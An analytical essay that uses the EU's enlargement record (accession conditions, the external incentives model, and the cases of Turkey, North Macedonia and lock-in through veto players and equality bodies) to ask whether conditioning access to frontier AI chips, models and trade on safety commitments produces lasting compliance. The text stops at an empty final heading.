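# Does conditional access to frontier AI produce lasting safety compliance? Evidence from European Union membership

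## What is being compared: joining the European Union and gaining access to frontier AI

Conditional access means granting something valuable, such as membership of an organisation or use of a technology, only to those who meet stated conditions. It matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models and the hardware behind them, because a handful of governments and companies control most of the supply. For example, a government might license the export of tens of thousands of advanced chips only if the buying state passes an AI safety law and opens an office to enforce it. The question is whether that office would still be enforcing the law five years after the chips arrive.

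AI access deals are too recent to show whether conditional access produces lasting safety compliance. The European Union (EU) offers a longer record. Between 2004 and 2013 it admitted thirteen states, most of them formerly communist, after each had changed its laws and institutions to meet EU requirements. While they waited, the EU had great leverage over them because it could grant or withhold membership, which they badly wanted. Most of that leverage ended when they joined, so it is possible to compare what each state did before and after.

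### How a state joins the European Union

The European Council (1993), which brings together the leaders of the member states, set the conditions at a summit in Copenhagen in June 1993. It agreed that the countries of Central and Eastern Europe with association agreements could become members if they wished and met the conditions. A candidate had to have stable institutions guaranteeing democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. It also needed a working market economy that could withstand competition inside the Union, and the ability to take on the obligations of membership. The leaders would also consider the Union's capacity to absorb new members, which candidates could do little about, so a state could meet every condition and still have to wait.

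Most of the detailed work of joining the EU concerns the acquis, the body of EU law. According to the European Commission's *Acceding countries*, it includes the treaties, the legislation and court rulings that follow from them, and the Union's international agreements. A candidate must accept all of it before joining and write it into national law. The acquis also keeps changing, so new members face rules that did not exist when they applied.

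Negotiators divide the acquis into chapters, currently 35, each covering one policy area. The European Commission's *Steps towards joining* describes the order of events. Talks begin only after existing members agree unanimously. The Commission, the EU's executive, then screens each chapter with the candidate to see how far national law falls short. It may recommend opening the chapter at once or setting opening benchmarks, which the candidate must meet before talks on that chapter start. For most chapters the EU also sets closing benchmarks, and no chapter closes until every member government is satisfied. For the two chapters that cover courts, fundamental rights and policing, the Commission also proposed interim benchmarks, which a candidate would have to meet before the EU set the closing ones.

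Throughout the talks, the Commission monitors whether the candidate is keeping its promises. It publishes its findings on the Western Balkan candidates every autumn, and it reported yearly on the earlier entrants too. Candidates receive some benefits before they join, but the largest, full membership with a vote, comes at the end. The Copenhagen leaders approved trade concessions and continued funding for Central and Eastern Europe on the same day they set the conditions, and Western Balkan states have duty-free access to EU markets long before they join.

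At that point the two sides write an accession treaty, which sets the terms of membership and any transition periods. The Council, the Commission and the European Parliament must support it, and the candidate and every existing member must ratify it. Between signing the treaty and joining, the state may speak but not vote in EU bodies. According to the Commission, monitoring continues "until the accession itself".

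Ten states joined in 2004: Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Poland, Slovakia and Slovenia. Bulgaria and Romania followed in 2007, and Croatia in 2013. Accession changed the bargaining position of each at a stroke. The new member gained a vote on EU law and a share of the regular budget. The EU could no longer hold back membership, and its treaties contain no procedure for expelling anyone. (Bulgaria and Romania were a partial exception to the end of monitoring, since the Commission went on reporting on their courts and their handling of corruption.)

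The EU kept a set of penalties. The political scientists Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, point out that even the heaviest penalty harms a state far less than exclusion would have. The penalties also depend on what a member violates. If a member breaks ordinary EU law, the Commission can take it to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. If a member undermines democracy, the EU can in principle suspend some of its rights under Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union, but only after all the other members agree that a serious and persistent breach has occurred, so a single friendly government can block the suspension.

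### Compute, models and trade

Access to frontier AI comes in three kinds, and each leaves the supplier with a different amount of leverage afterwards.

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI models. The United States controls much of the supply through export licences, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security grants or refuses. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, in addition to the countries already covered. American-owned companies in those five countries are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The bureau can also loosen its terms, as it did in January with its *Revision to License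 Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved some chip exports to China from presumed refusal to case-by-case review.

Suppliers cannot easily take back chips they have delivered, but American law still applies after delivery. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the November rule also covers later changes of use, so the owner of a data centre abroad who starts renting large amounts of compute to Chinese companies needs a licence at that point. For existing operators who continue without a licence, the rule names "future export restrictions" as the consequence. That threat is much weaker against an owner who has enough chips than against one who wants more.

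It also works less well on a buyer who has another seller. In early 2025, the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) described American firms as by far the dominant exporters of AI hardware, and said that the Chinese manufacturer Huawei had apparently built no data centres abroad with its own advanced chips. Within China, the American designer Nvidia's share of the AI chip market fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to figures from the market researcher IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia still led in the chips that developers use to train the most advanced models, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). These market shares cover only China and do not show how many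 chips Chinese firms could spare for buyers elsewhere.

Access to models takes two forms. In the first, hosted access, the model stays on the supplier's computers and the customer uses it over a network, so the supplier can quickly switch it off. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company on 12 June 2026 to cut off two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) noted. Eighteen days later, Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reported that the Commerce Department had lifted the restrictions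 after a review. Hosted access to an American model thus depends on both the developer and the US government.

The other form is possession of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run it without the developer, and no one can switch it off remotely. The decision to hand over weights lies mainly with the company that trained the model. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have placed export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the export category it had created for weights.

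Trade privileges are the right to sell into a market and the tariff charged on a country's goods when they enter it. The EU sets both for all its members, while in the United States Congress and the president do. Both have begun to connect trade with AI. The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on companies that want to sell very large general-purpose models in Europe, but no conditions on foreign governments. Under the November chip rule, by contrast, countries that tolerate evasion of the chip controls could face import restrictions, among other measures. A trade privilege is valuable only while it continues, so the side that grants it keeps some leverage as long as the other side wants to sell.

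A transfer of weights is the closest match for EU accession, because the supplier gives up control on a single day and cannot undo it. Hosted access is the least similar. Chips fall in between because the supplier cannot take back a delivered chip, but the chip becomes outdated, and a state that wants to stay near the frontier will soon need the next generation.

### What a state could promise

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals researchers and campaigners had made since 2023 for agreements between states. The review and current practice suggest four main kinds of commitment.

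A state can promise to secure chips and model weights against theft, with guarded buildings, controls on staff and defences against hackers. It can set up a public institute to test models for dangerous abilities, as Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the EU had done in some form by early 2025. It can require developers to report to an authority any incident in which a model causes or nearly causes serious harm.

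The fourth commitment, limiting dangerous development, is by far the most demanding. Most proposals start from a compute threshold, a number of calculations used in training above which special rules apply. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues collected range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>, a ten-thousandfold spread, and some would ban training above a higher threshold. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which developers above a threshold would submit to audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national institutes could pause development when it found the risks unacceptable. A government that joined would give up much more than the money it takes to open a testing institute, because the network could halt its leading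 company's main project.

All four can count as safety commitments, but the conditions in actual chip deals have mostly served a different purpose, security against diversion. Safety, as Scholefield and colleagues use the term, concerns harm from the AI system, either because someone uses it to attack computer networks or make a biological weapon, or because it malfunctions, in the worst case by escaping human control. Security against diversion concerns who gets the technology. The November 2026 rule cites diversion as the reason for singling out the five new countries, specifically the risk that companies from China and other embargoed states will use American computing power for military and intelligence purposes. The Carnegie Endowment describes a similar earlier deal, in which the Emirati company G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as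 a partner to get Nvidia chips.

Protecting model weights from theft serves both aims, preventing diversion and improving safety, because a thief can remove a powerful model's safeguards, which is dangerous whichever country the thief works for. Other measures may serve only one aim. A data centre in Malaysia could fully serve the purpose of the November rule by turning away every Chinese customer, while a local company used it to train a model that nobody had tested. If Malaysia then kept Chinese customers out for twenty years, that would be good evidence about how conditional access affects diversion, but weak evidence about how it affects safety, which the supplier may care about less and check less often.

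### Three tests of compliance

A state's compliance can be formal, practical or durable, and each level demands more than the last. Formal compliance requires only that the state adopt the rule. If it promised a testing institute, a statute, a budget line and a director are enough. Practical compliance requires that the state apply the rule. The institute gets access to new models before release and employs people who can test them, and its warnings are acted on even when a well-connected company objects. Durable compliance is practical compliance that continues after the leverage behind it has weakened or gone. The institute would still test models, and companies would still heed its warnings, after the state had received its chips or found another seller.

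It is hard to test whether compliance lasts when the reward is access to frontier AI. Each EU member has an accession date, so a researcher can compare its compliance before and after joining. A state that buys chips in yearly batches is always waiting for the next shipment, so it may comply for a decade without anyone learning whether it would continue without that incentive.

Keeping a rule can also require changing it. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability, so most threshold proposals provide for regular revision, and two researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues want one as often as every couple of months. If a state left its threshold unchanged for years, the rule would still be on the books, but more and more of the models it was meant to cover would fall below it. New EU members are in a similar position, since they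 must keep adopting EU laws passed after they joined.

Lasting compliance also does not prove that the conditions caused it. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier at first assumed that meeting EU conditions is always a burden for a government, since otherwise it would have adopted the rules unprompted. They later accepted that some governments welcome outside conditions because these help them push through reforms they already wanted. A state with such a government would pass all three tests, and might have done so without any conditions.

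### Four views

There are four main views of what conditional access can achieve.

- Conditions change behaviour only until entry: on Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier's external incentives model, a state complies while the reward on offer exceeds the domestic cost, so its effort should slacken once it has the reward.
- Conditions leave lasting compliance behind, because by the time the reward arrives they have created agencies, professional habits and business interests that make the new rules hard to remove.
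- Access should stay conditional for good, with chips, models and trade terms granted in revocable portions so that the supplier never runs out of leverage.
- Access is too unreliable and too replaceable to secure safety, since suppliers change their terms for reasons of their own and recipients can look for another source.

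## The view that conditions change behaviour only until entry

A government that adopts a rule only to earn a reward has no further reason to keep the rule once the reward arrives. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier developed this idea into the external incentives model to explain why the former communist candidates adopted so much EU law before they joined, and the model fitted those years well. Before the EU offered membership, governments copied its rules only selectively. After the offer, the conditions for membership became the main reason governments adopted them. Some governments adopted EU rules because officials had come to think them right, or because the rules seemed to solve a problem at home, but these motives mattered mostly where membership was not at stake.

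### The four parts of the bargain

In the model, accession is a negotiation in which each side wants the best deal for itself. The EU sets conditions and offers a reward, and the candidate complies if the reward matters more to it than the burden of complying. If the candidate refuses, the EU typically only withholds the reward. The side that needs a deal less can demand more, and that was usually the EU. In 2016 the EU accounted for almost three-quarters of the Western Balkans' trade, while the region supplied about 1% of EU imports.

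Whether conditions work depends partly on how large the reward is and how soon it comes. Money and voting power influence governments more than praise does, and the prospect of full membership can motivate reforms that a trade agreement cannot. A reward due next year is also a stronger incentive than the same reward in ten years.

Conditions also need to be clear, because a government that does not know exactly what it must do will delay, do too little or do the wrong thing. The EU can help by spelling out its conditions, reporting regularly on progress, and stating which conditions it will not waive.

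Credibility is the hardest part, because the candidate has to comply before the EU admits it. The candidate must believe both the promise that it will get in if it complies and the threat that it will stay out if it does not. LSE's *Why the EU should open accession negotiations with Albania and North Macedonia* (2019) argues that governments need to be certain of both. But what makes one credible can undermine the other. If the EU could easily do without a candidate, its threat is believable, but the candidate may doubt that the EU will ever let it in. During the talks, the promise becomes more credible and the threat less so, because the EU would find it awkward to refuse a state it has spent years preparing for membership.

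Disagreement among existing members damages credibility as well. Freyburg and Richter argue that candidates listen to what politicians in individual member states say, and discount the EU's official offer when the two differ. A rival power that offers something comparable on easier terms would also weaken the EU's bargaining position.

Finally, there may be domestic obstacles to adopting the rules. A government may fear losing an election or a coalition partner. A veto player, a person or body whose consent is required, may refuse the change. Or the state may lack the staff and money. In Central and Eastern Europe, the fear of losing power mattered mainly for the EU's democratic conditions and much less for its market rules.

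### The bargain in numbers

Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier describe the model in words. The formula here is only an illustration of their argument, with invented numbers. A government that reasons this way complies before entry if

d<sup>t</sup> × (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) × B > C

B is the value of the reward, and C is the burden of adopting the rules, which the government bears now. The chance of getting the reward is p<sub>1</sub> if the state complies and p<sub>0</sub> if it does not. Only the difference between these chances matters, because a state that would probably get in anyway gains little by complying. The reward comes after t years, and d is the yearly discount factor, the share of the reward's value that remains after each year of delay, which is low for a government that expects to lose the next election.

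Suppose the reward is worth 100, the state has a 90% chance of getting it if it complies and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and it must wait five years with a discount factor of 0.9. The left side is then 0.9<sup>5</sup> × 0.8 × 100, or about 47. If compliance costs 30, the government complies.

Suppose one existing member threatens a veto, and p<sub>1</sub> falls to 0.4. The left side drops to about 18, and the government refuses, although neither the reward nor the cost has changed. To change its decision by raising the reward alone, the EU would have to increase B from 100 to about 170.

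Other weaknesses can have the same effect. With p<sub>1</sub> back at 0.9, a weak threat (p<sub>0</sub> of 0.5) lowers the left side to about 24, and a ten-year wait with the original probabilities lowers it to about 28. Clarity enters the formula through the two probabilities. If the conditions are vague, a willing government may fail to meet them, which lowers p<sub>1</sub>, and an unwilling one may get away with partial compliance, which raises p<sub>0</sub>.

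The formula also implies that leverage can weaken before the day of entry. Steunenberg and Dimitrova (2007), in *Compliance in the EU enlargement process*, analysed the talks as a bargaining game. They found that a candidate has an incentive to stop cooperating once it knows the final date, so the effect of conditionality "decreases sharply when the accession date is set". In the invented numbers, a state with one year to go might be sure of entry if it complies and 90% sure if it does not. The left side is then 9, so the government will skip any remaining reform that costs more than 9.

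According to Steunenberg and Dimitrova, the EU tried to prevent this by dividing the accession process into stages, attaching conditions to each, and keeping candidates unsure of their entry date. Uncertainty about the date maintains the threat of withholding membership, but it is risky because too much of it makes a candidate doubt the promise of membership.

### After entry

Once a state has joined, it has the reward, and it cannot recover what it spent on adopting the rules. What matters each year is whether keeping a rule costs more than breaking it. In the same illustrative spirit, the government keeps the rule if

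q × S > U

where U is the yearly cost of applying the rule, S the size of the penalty for breaking it, and q the chance that the penalty actually follows.

A hypothetical new member has set up an independent body to appoint judges. Keeping the body means losing influence over the courts, which the government values at 6 a year. The penalty for dismantling it is 40, but all the other members must agree to impose it, and the government puts the chance of that at 5%. The expected penalty is therefore 2, less than the 6 the government would gain, so it lets the reform lapse. The same state also has a safety inspectorate for toys, which costs 1 a year to run. The fine for neglecting it is only 10, but a court can impose it without the other governments' agreement, and the chance of that is 30%. The expected fine is 3, more than the inspectorate costs, so the inspections continue.

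This second test does not include the initial cost C. A government may therefore keep a laboratory that was very expensive to build if it is cheap to run, and may repeal a rule that was very easy to enact if it annoys ministers every year.

The Commission seems to share the worry about what happens after entry. According to WeBalkans' *2025 Enlargement Package shows progress towards EU membership for key enlargement partners* (2025), future accession treaties should contain stronger safeguards against states backsliding on promises they made during the talks. In the test's terms, that would mean raising q or S for members.

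For AI, the second test would apply to a state that already holds a copy of a model's weights. A state that buys chips every year faces the first test again with each order. Its wait is much shorter than an EU candidate's, so discounting matters less and whether it complies depends almost entirely on the gap between p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>0</sub>.

### The 2005 warning and the 2017 reassessment

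In 2005, a year after the first ten states had joined, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier wrote that candidates had often adopted EU rules only superficially, and that governments would stop applying them, or even reverse them, when conditionality weakened after accession. They suggested that if compliance nevertheless lasted, something other than incentives might explain it, such as officials having come to accept the rules as proper.

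Twelve years later they reviewed what had happened. The table puts their summary into words.

| Setting | Incentive | Credibility | Domestic costs | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central and Eastern Europe before joining | Very strong | Good | Moderate | Good |
| The same states after joining: market rules | Weak | Good | Low | Good |
| The same states after joining: democracy | Strong on paper | Governments did not believe the threat | High | Poor |
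| Western Balkans and Turkey before joining | Very strong | Governments did not believe the promise | High | Poor |

The model was least accurate on market rules. Most of the new members broke them less often than most of the old ones, which Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier called "puzzling" under the model. Epstein and Sedelmeier had already noticed in 2008 that outside influence was lasting longer in some areas than an incentive-based account would predict. The model was more accurate on democracy. It correctly implied that the EU would not be able to reverse the damage in Hungary and Poland, but it could not explain why the worst cases arose there.

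A defender of the model can still explain why states keep the market rules by arguing that compliance costs are low and fines are fairly likely, so q × S exceeds U. This may well be right, but if an analyst infers a rule's low cost only from the state's compliance, the model can fit any outcome. A proper test would estimate the costs before looking at whether states complied. In the 2019 version of their reassessment, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier accepted part of this criticism, saying that the model's conditions were highly abstract and hard to test without more detail, and that it had taken generally favourable background conditions for granted.

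They were also judging their own model and relied on existing studies, including some of their own. Boehmelt and Tina Freyburg had complained in 2013 that there was little systematic research beyond small sets of qualitative cases. The evidence for the model's good record before accession is therefore weaker than its influence might suggest.

### When the promise fades: Turkey and North Macedonia

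This view assumes that governments reform in order to gain membership. If so, reform should slow when they stop believing they will be admitted. Turkey and North Macedonia offer a test of this assumption, but they cannot show what a government does after entry because neither has joined.

Turkey became an official candidate in 1999. The AKP, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party, came to power with its own reasons to limit the secular establishment that had long dominated the state, and its early reforms led the EU to open accession talks in 2005. By then the promise of membership was already weak. In surveys between 2005 and 2010, 55% to 59% of respondents in the EU opposed Turkish membership, and most remained opposed even if Turkey met the conditions. France and Austria said they would put Turkish entry to a referendum. When Turkey would not extend its customs union with the EU to Cyprus, the EU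 blocked part of the talks, and by 2017 about half the chapters were frozen, mostly by Cypriot and French vetoes. In the formula, p<sub>1</sub> had fallen close to p<sub>0</sub>.

After 2005 the Turkish government continued reform only in selected areas, mostly where it suited its own interests, and from about 2010 it mostly moved backwards. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier regard Turkey as the clearest case of the EU losing its influence because its promise of membership was failing. But domestic politics also changed, which makes the effect of that promise hard to isolate. Once the AKP had weakened its rivals in the state, further reform would mostly have limited the AKP itself, so the party may have had more to lose from complying just as the promise faded.

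North Macedonia, then called Macedonia, was an early and eager reformer. It applied to join the EU in 2004, became a candidate in 2005 and passed many laws to match the EU's. The Commission repeatedly recommended opening talks, but from 2009 Greece blocked them because it objected to the country's name. Reform slowed from 2010, and a wiretapping scandal in 2015 revealed that Nikola Gruevski's government had meanwhile tightened its hold on the state.

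Some of this decline might have happened anyway, because Freedom House's democracy scores for the whole region stopped improving after 2009 and fell from 2013. But reform also picked up briefly in 2012 and 2013, when a new dialogue with the EU seemed likely to bypass the name dispute. This is better evidence of the EU's influence than the decline is, because the same government was in office and the visible change was in the prospect of talks.

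Macedonia then made an unusually large concession in its bid for membership. Under the Prespa agreement of 2018 it changed its name to North Macedonia, and Greece dropped its objection. But France blocked the opening of talks in 2019, and Bulgaria did so in 2020 in a dispute over history and language. In 2022 the EU's governments set a new condition for further progress, that North Macedonia amend its constitution to recognise Bulgarians as one of the country's communities.

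North Macedonia has not passed the amendment. In November 2026 the Commission found that the country had not tried to adopt it, according to SkopjeDiem's *EC Progress Report* (2026). Later that month, Vreme's *Severna Makedonija i EU* (2026) reported that North Macedonia had yet to open its first cluster, or group of chapters. On a visit in July the enlargement commissioner, Marta Kos, said that the amendment was necessary but that the EU could not give guarantees in advance, according to Federalna's *Kos u Skoplju* (2026). The prime minister, Hristijan Mickoski, replied that his country had made hard decisions because it believed the EU would judge each one objectively and predictably.

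DTT-NET's *North Macedonia’s PM ready to change Constitution imposed by Bulgaria* (2026) reported that in September Mickoski offered to change the constitution, with the change taking effect only after every member had ratified North Macedonia's accession treaty. The model predicts this kind of offer from a government that doubts the promise. In the earlier example with p<sub>1</sub> at 0.4, the state refused because it had to bear a cost of 30 now for something worth 18. If it bears that cost only when the reward arrives, the expected cost today is 0.59 × 0.4 × 30, or about 7, and the deal becomes worthwhile. The government would still have to find the votes for the amendment, which would do it some political damage. More recently the two sides have turned to a smaller step, an action plan for minority rights, which Jutarnji list's *Jedna rečenica u ustavu, šest godina blokade* (2026) described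 as a test of trust before any constitutional change.

Compliance with the earlier concession has slipped a little. Gaveas (2026), in *ΕΕ*, reported that the Commission had recorded government officials failing to observe the Prespa agreement, and SkopjeDiem mentioned cases in which people did not use the new name. But the government has stepped up its work under the EU's Growth Plan, which offers more money and gradual entry to the single market, according to Republika English's *EU report finds progress in various areas* (2026). The Commission also saw some progress in the courts, though none against corruption. The government is working for a small reward it can see while refusing to do what is required for a large one it doubts, much as the model implies.

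Turkey has hardly any promise of EU membership left. Accession talks have been stalled since 2018. In 2026 the European Parliament's rapporteur on Turkey left no room for future membership, according to iefimerida.gr's *Έκθεση κόλαφος για την ένταξη της Τουρκίας στην ΕΕ* (2026). That November, the Commission wrote that the gap between Turkey's stated aim of joining and its backsliding on the basic political criteria "has widened further", according to Al-Monitor's *Turkey says EU comments on its rights record, judiciary are 'prejudiced, unfair'* (2026). The Türkiye Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Regarding the European Commission’s 2026 Report on Türkiye* (2026) rejected the criticism as unfounded.

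When the reward was close and believable, candidates accepted equally painful conditions. The EU made the start of Croatia's talks depend on the arrest of Ante Gotovina, a general wanted for war crimes, and Croatia cooperated with the international tribunal. In 2011 the EU told Serbia that it would move no closer to membership without a constructive dialogue with Kosovo, whose independence Serbia rejects. Serbia complied, and the Commission promptly recommended it for candidate status.

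The candidates closest to entry are also moving fastest. Montenegro had provisionally closed 21 chapters by November 2026 and could close the rest by the end of the year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU candidates accelerate, but stark contrasts persist in accession progress* (2026). Albania, Moldova and Ukraine had also advanced quickly. But the EU's governments decide when a chapter closes, so some of this speed may reflect their eagerness to enlarge, which would also weaken their threat to withhold membership.

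Serbia is a less clear case. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier wrote in 2017 that no dispute with a member state was durably blocking its path to membership, yet the Commission found no substantive progress in the country's accession talks over the past year. Serbia's leaders may doubt the promise of membership, or they may think the reforms would reduce their power.

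## The view that conditions leave lasting compliance behind

The external incentives model covers what a government gains and loses from a rule at a given moment, but leaves out the possibility that years of preparing for membership change the state itself. On this view, the EU needed enough leverage to make candidates change, but only until those changes would be hard for a later government to reverse.

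Political scientists call this lock-in, meaning that a reform persists because institutions, interests or opponents of change now protect it. In the earlier illustration, a government dismantled its judicial appointments body because it valued the added influence at 6 a year and expected a penalty of only 2. Suppose lawyers and investors who rely on the courts would now also punish the government for doing this, adding 5 a year to the penalty. The total penalty of 7 would exceed the gain of 6, so the government would keep the body even though the EU had done nothing new.

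### Staff and procedures built for EU law

The acquis ran to some 80,000 pages (Chiva 2021, *Enlargement*). Most candidates had weak civil services and slow parliaments. *Compliance after Conditionality* (Sedelmeier 2016) describes how governments coped by moving the work to the centre of the executive and using fast-track procedures that bypassed parliament. In three new members studied by the political scientist Radoslaw Zubek, central offices tracked the progress of each promised law and checked the quality of the result. Another researcher called such offices "islands of excellence" in otherwise weak administrations.

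The EU also paid for some of this capacity. According to Chiva, the EU's Phare programme offered the ten post-communist candidates about €1.5 billion a year in the early 2000s, and officials from member states came to work alongside officials in the candidate countries. One of these joint projects, between Spain and Romania in 2001, produced Romania's National Agency for Equal Opportunities.

A ministry that already has lawyers and a tracking system spends less each year on complying with new EU directives. But these resources helped mainly with technical rules, and much less once an issue became politically contested. Some governments also scaled them back after accession.

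### Officials who wanted a good report

Candidate governments used the Commission's yearly reports to compare themselves with one another, and competed to improve their position. Sedelmeier argues that this taught officials to link compliance with being a deserving member, even though many resented the process. He had similarly suggested in *After conditionality* (2008) that the new members' good early compliance record might come partly from a greater sensitivity to shaming.

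Shaming works only on a government that wants to be a good member, and a Eurosceptic government may even enjoy the criticism. So if the yearly reports taught officials this lesson, a government's attitude to the EU should affect compliance in the new members but not in the old ones, which never went through the process.

### Why did the new members comply so well?

In a 2016 study, Sedelmeier tested both explanations on the ten states that joined in 2004 and the fifteen older members. He measured compliance by counting the Commission's reasoned opinions and referrals to the Court of Justice between 2005 and 2010. A reasoned opinion is the second formal stage of proceedings against a member for breaking EU law.

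He used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that occur together with an outcome. Each state got a score between 0 and 1 for how fully it belonged to a group such as "compliant states". A new member with fewer than 50 decisions against it scored close to 1, and one with more than 200 scored close to 0. The midpoint was 100 decisions for new members and 210 for old ones, so a new member with 150 counted as a laggard, while an old member with the same number would have counted as more compliant than not.

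Sedelmeier considered seven conditions: a state's voting power in the EU, trade with other members, net receipts from the EU budget, governing parties' support for European integration, administrative capacity, veto players, and culture of obeying the law. He measured administrative capacity by the general effectiveness of government in old members and by a score for the machinery that coordinated EU business in new ones. Seven conditions can combine in 128 ways, far too many for so few states, so he first looked for conditions that make a government want to comply and then added those that affect whether it can.

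The table gives his results. Consistency measures how reliably states with the combination had the outcome, and coverage measures how much of the outcome the combination accounts for. Both run from 0 to 1.

| Group and outcome | Combination of conditions | Consistency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New members, good compliance | Little voting power and a pro-EU government, plus either strong EU coordination or few veto players | 0.87 | 0.88 |
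| New members, poor compliance | Weak EU coordination and a weak culture of obeying the law | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Old members, good compliance | High general administrative capacity | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Old members, poor compliance | Low general administrative capacity and few veto players | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The evidence supported both explanations. Every combination of factors that led to good compliance among the new members included a pro-EU government, but having one made no difference among the old members. Specialised capacity also mattered, although a new member with few veto players could comply well without it.

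The evidence is only suggestive. It covers just ten states, and Sedelmeier had scores for their coordination machinery from only one year. He also inferred from the pattern that officials had learned, without observing it directly. A pro-EU government might comply because its voters like the EU, regardless of what its civil servants learned from the yearly reports. Sedelmeier thought both legacies could erode, since governments can close offices, and officials may lose their zeal when they notice that most other members do not try as hard.

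### Veto players and the equality bodies

Skilled staff and a wish to be a good member do not protect a rule from a government that wants to remove it. Sedelmeier (2012), in *Is europeanisation through conditionality sustainable?*, looked for what does protect rules. He first considered whether new members had a good compliance record because they had done the work of adopting EU laws before they joined, and concluded that this was not the reason. If it were, they should have complied well with directives due before accession and badly with later ones. All members break old directives less often than new ones, so he compared the size of this gap across states.

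Sedelmeier then compared institutions for gender equality at work in five new members. EU law did not require such a body until October 2005, more than a year after accession, but some governments created one earlier to avoid changing their laws twice. For each state, he asked whether the governing parties wanted the institution and whether a veto player could stop them from changing it.

The institution needed protection only where the government had turned against it, and its survival there depended mainly on veto players. This was surprising because researchers had usually treated veto players as obstacles to EU influence. The finding broadly matched an earlier study of minority rights after accession.

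If a state had failed to create the institution before it joined, veto players could also block a later government that wanted to create it. Sedelmeier also found that undoing an earlier reform seemed easier than making up for a missing one. A supplier that hopes for lock-in therefore needs the institution in place before it gives the reward, because a promise to build one later is likely to be broken.

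The Czech Republic is an example of blocked compliance. *Post-accession compliance with EU gender equality legislation in post-communist new member states* (2009) compared equality law and the powers of enforcement bodies in four countries, and found no significant difference before and after accession. In both periods, compliance was good in Hungary, Lithuania and Slovenia, and considerably worse in the Czech Republic. Chiva notes that the Czech Republic had joined without adopting all the EU's equality law. When its parliament passed an equal opportunities bill in 2008, President Václav Klaus vetoed it, arguing that inequality was a natural phenomenon.

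Lithuania's equal opportunities office is an example of an institution that has lasted since accession. Parliament chooses the ombudsperson by secret vote for a five-year term, and the office can bring legal proceedings in its own name, according to Equinet's *Office of the Equal Opportunities Ombudsperson of the Republic of Lithuania*. A minister who dislikes the ombudsperson's work cannot simply appoint someone else. The office was still reporting on gender equality almost 21 years after accession, in the Equal Opportunities Ombudsperson of Lithuania's *2024 Annual Report of the Equal Opportunities Ombudsperson* (2025).

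Avdeyeva's *Defending Women's Rights in Europe*, a study of Poland, the Czech Republic and Lithuania, found that governments kept their equality policies and institutions after accession despite the cost and a lack of popular support. Whether this holds for Poland depends on what counts as keeping an institution. Polak's *State Feminism in Poland* describes a Polish equality office that has lasted, but whose name and powers have changed many times since 1986. The office existed long before Poland applied to join the EU, so conditionality did not create it.

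An equality body can also keep its powers while employers ignore the law. Chiva cites research finding that Slovenia, Slovakia, Hungary and the Czech Republic tended to write EU social law into their statutes and then do little to enforce it. One reason, according to Börzel and Risse's *From Europeanisation to Diffusion*, is that states are less likely to follow an institution's rules in practice when they copy it from elsewhere without adapting it to local conditions. Lock-in can therefore preserve formal compliance without producing much practical compliance.

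Sedelmeier's two studies seem to disagree about veto players, probably because each measured something different. In the 2012 study, veto players protected the EU's reforms, but in the 2016 study, having few of them was one route to good compliance. The 2016 figures included many failures to adopt new law on time, and a veto player who stops a government from abolishing an equality body can also stop it from passing the law that the next directive requires. Veto players therefore help most with rules that can stay as they are.

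### Groups that would lose from repeal

The last source of lock-in is firms and campaigners outside the state. A firm that has spent money to meet a rule may want to keep it, because repeal would let in cheaper rivals that never paid to comply. Campaigners who have won a rule will also defend it, and they may know the law better than the ministry does.

The equality studies suggest that campaigners can improve compliance. *Post-accession compliance with EU gender equality legislation in post-communist new member states* identified two routes to sound equality law and strong enforcement bodies. In one, adjustment imposed little burden. In the other, a strong social democratic government worked alongside organisations with special expertise in EU equality law. Avdeyeva also found that reforms went furthest where women's groups formed coalitions with governing parties. Chiva cites researchers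 who traced Hungary's large gap between equality law and practice partly to the relative absence of such groups.

Preparing to join the EU strengthened some of these groups. Czech women's organisations gained better access to funding and more opportunities to influence the government. This supports the lock-in view, since conditionality helped create the groups that later defended the rules. But a country with strong campaigners and a sympathetic government might have adopted and kept equality law without the EU.

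The evidence on firms is thinner. If exporters were defending EU rules, compliance should be better in states that trade more with the EU. Some earlier studies found such a link, but Sedelmeier found in 2016 that trade made no difference once he controlled for voting power and government attitudes. Trade is a crude measure, though, because it does not show which firms had adapted to which rules.

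### What could hold an AI safety rule in place

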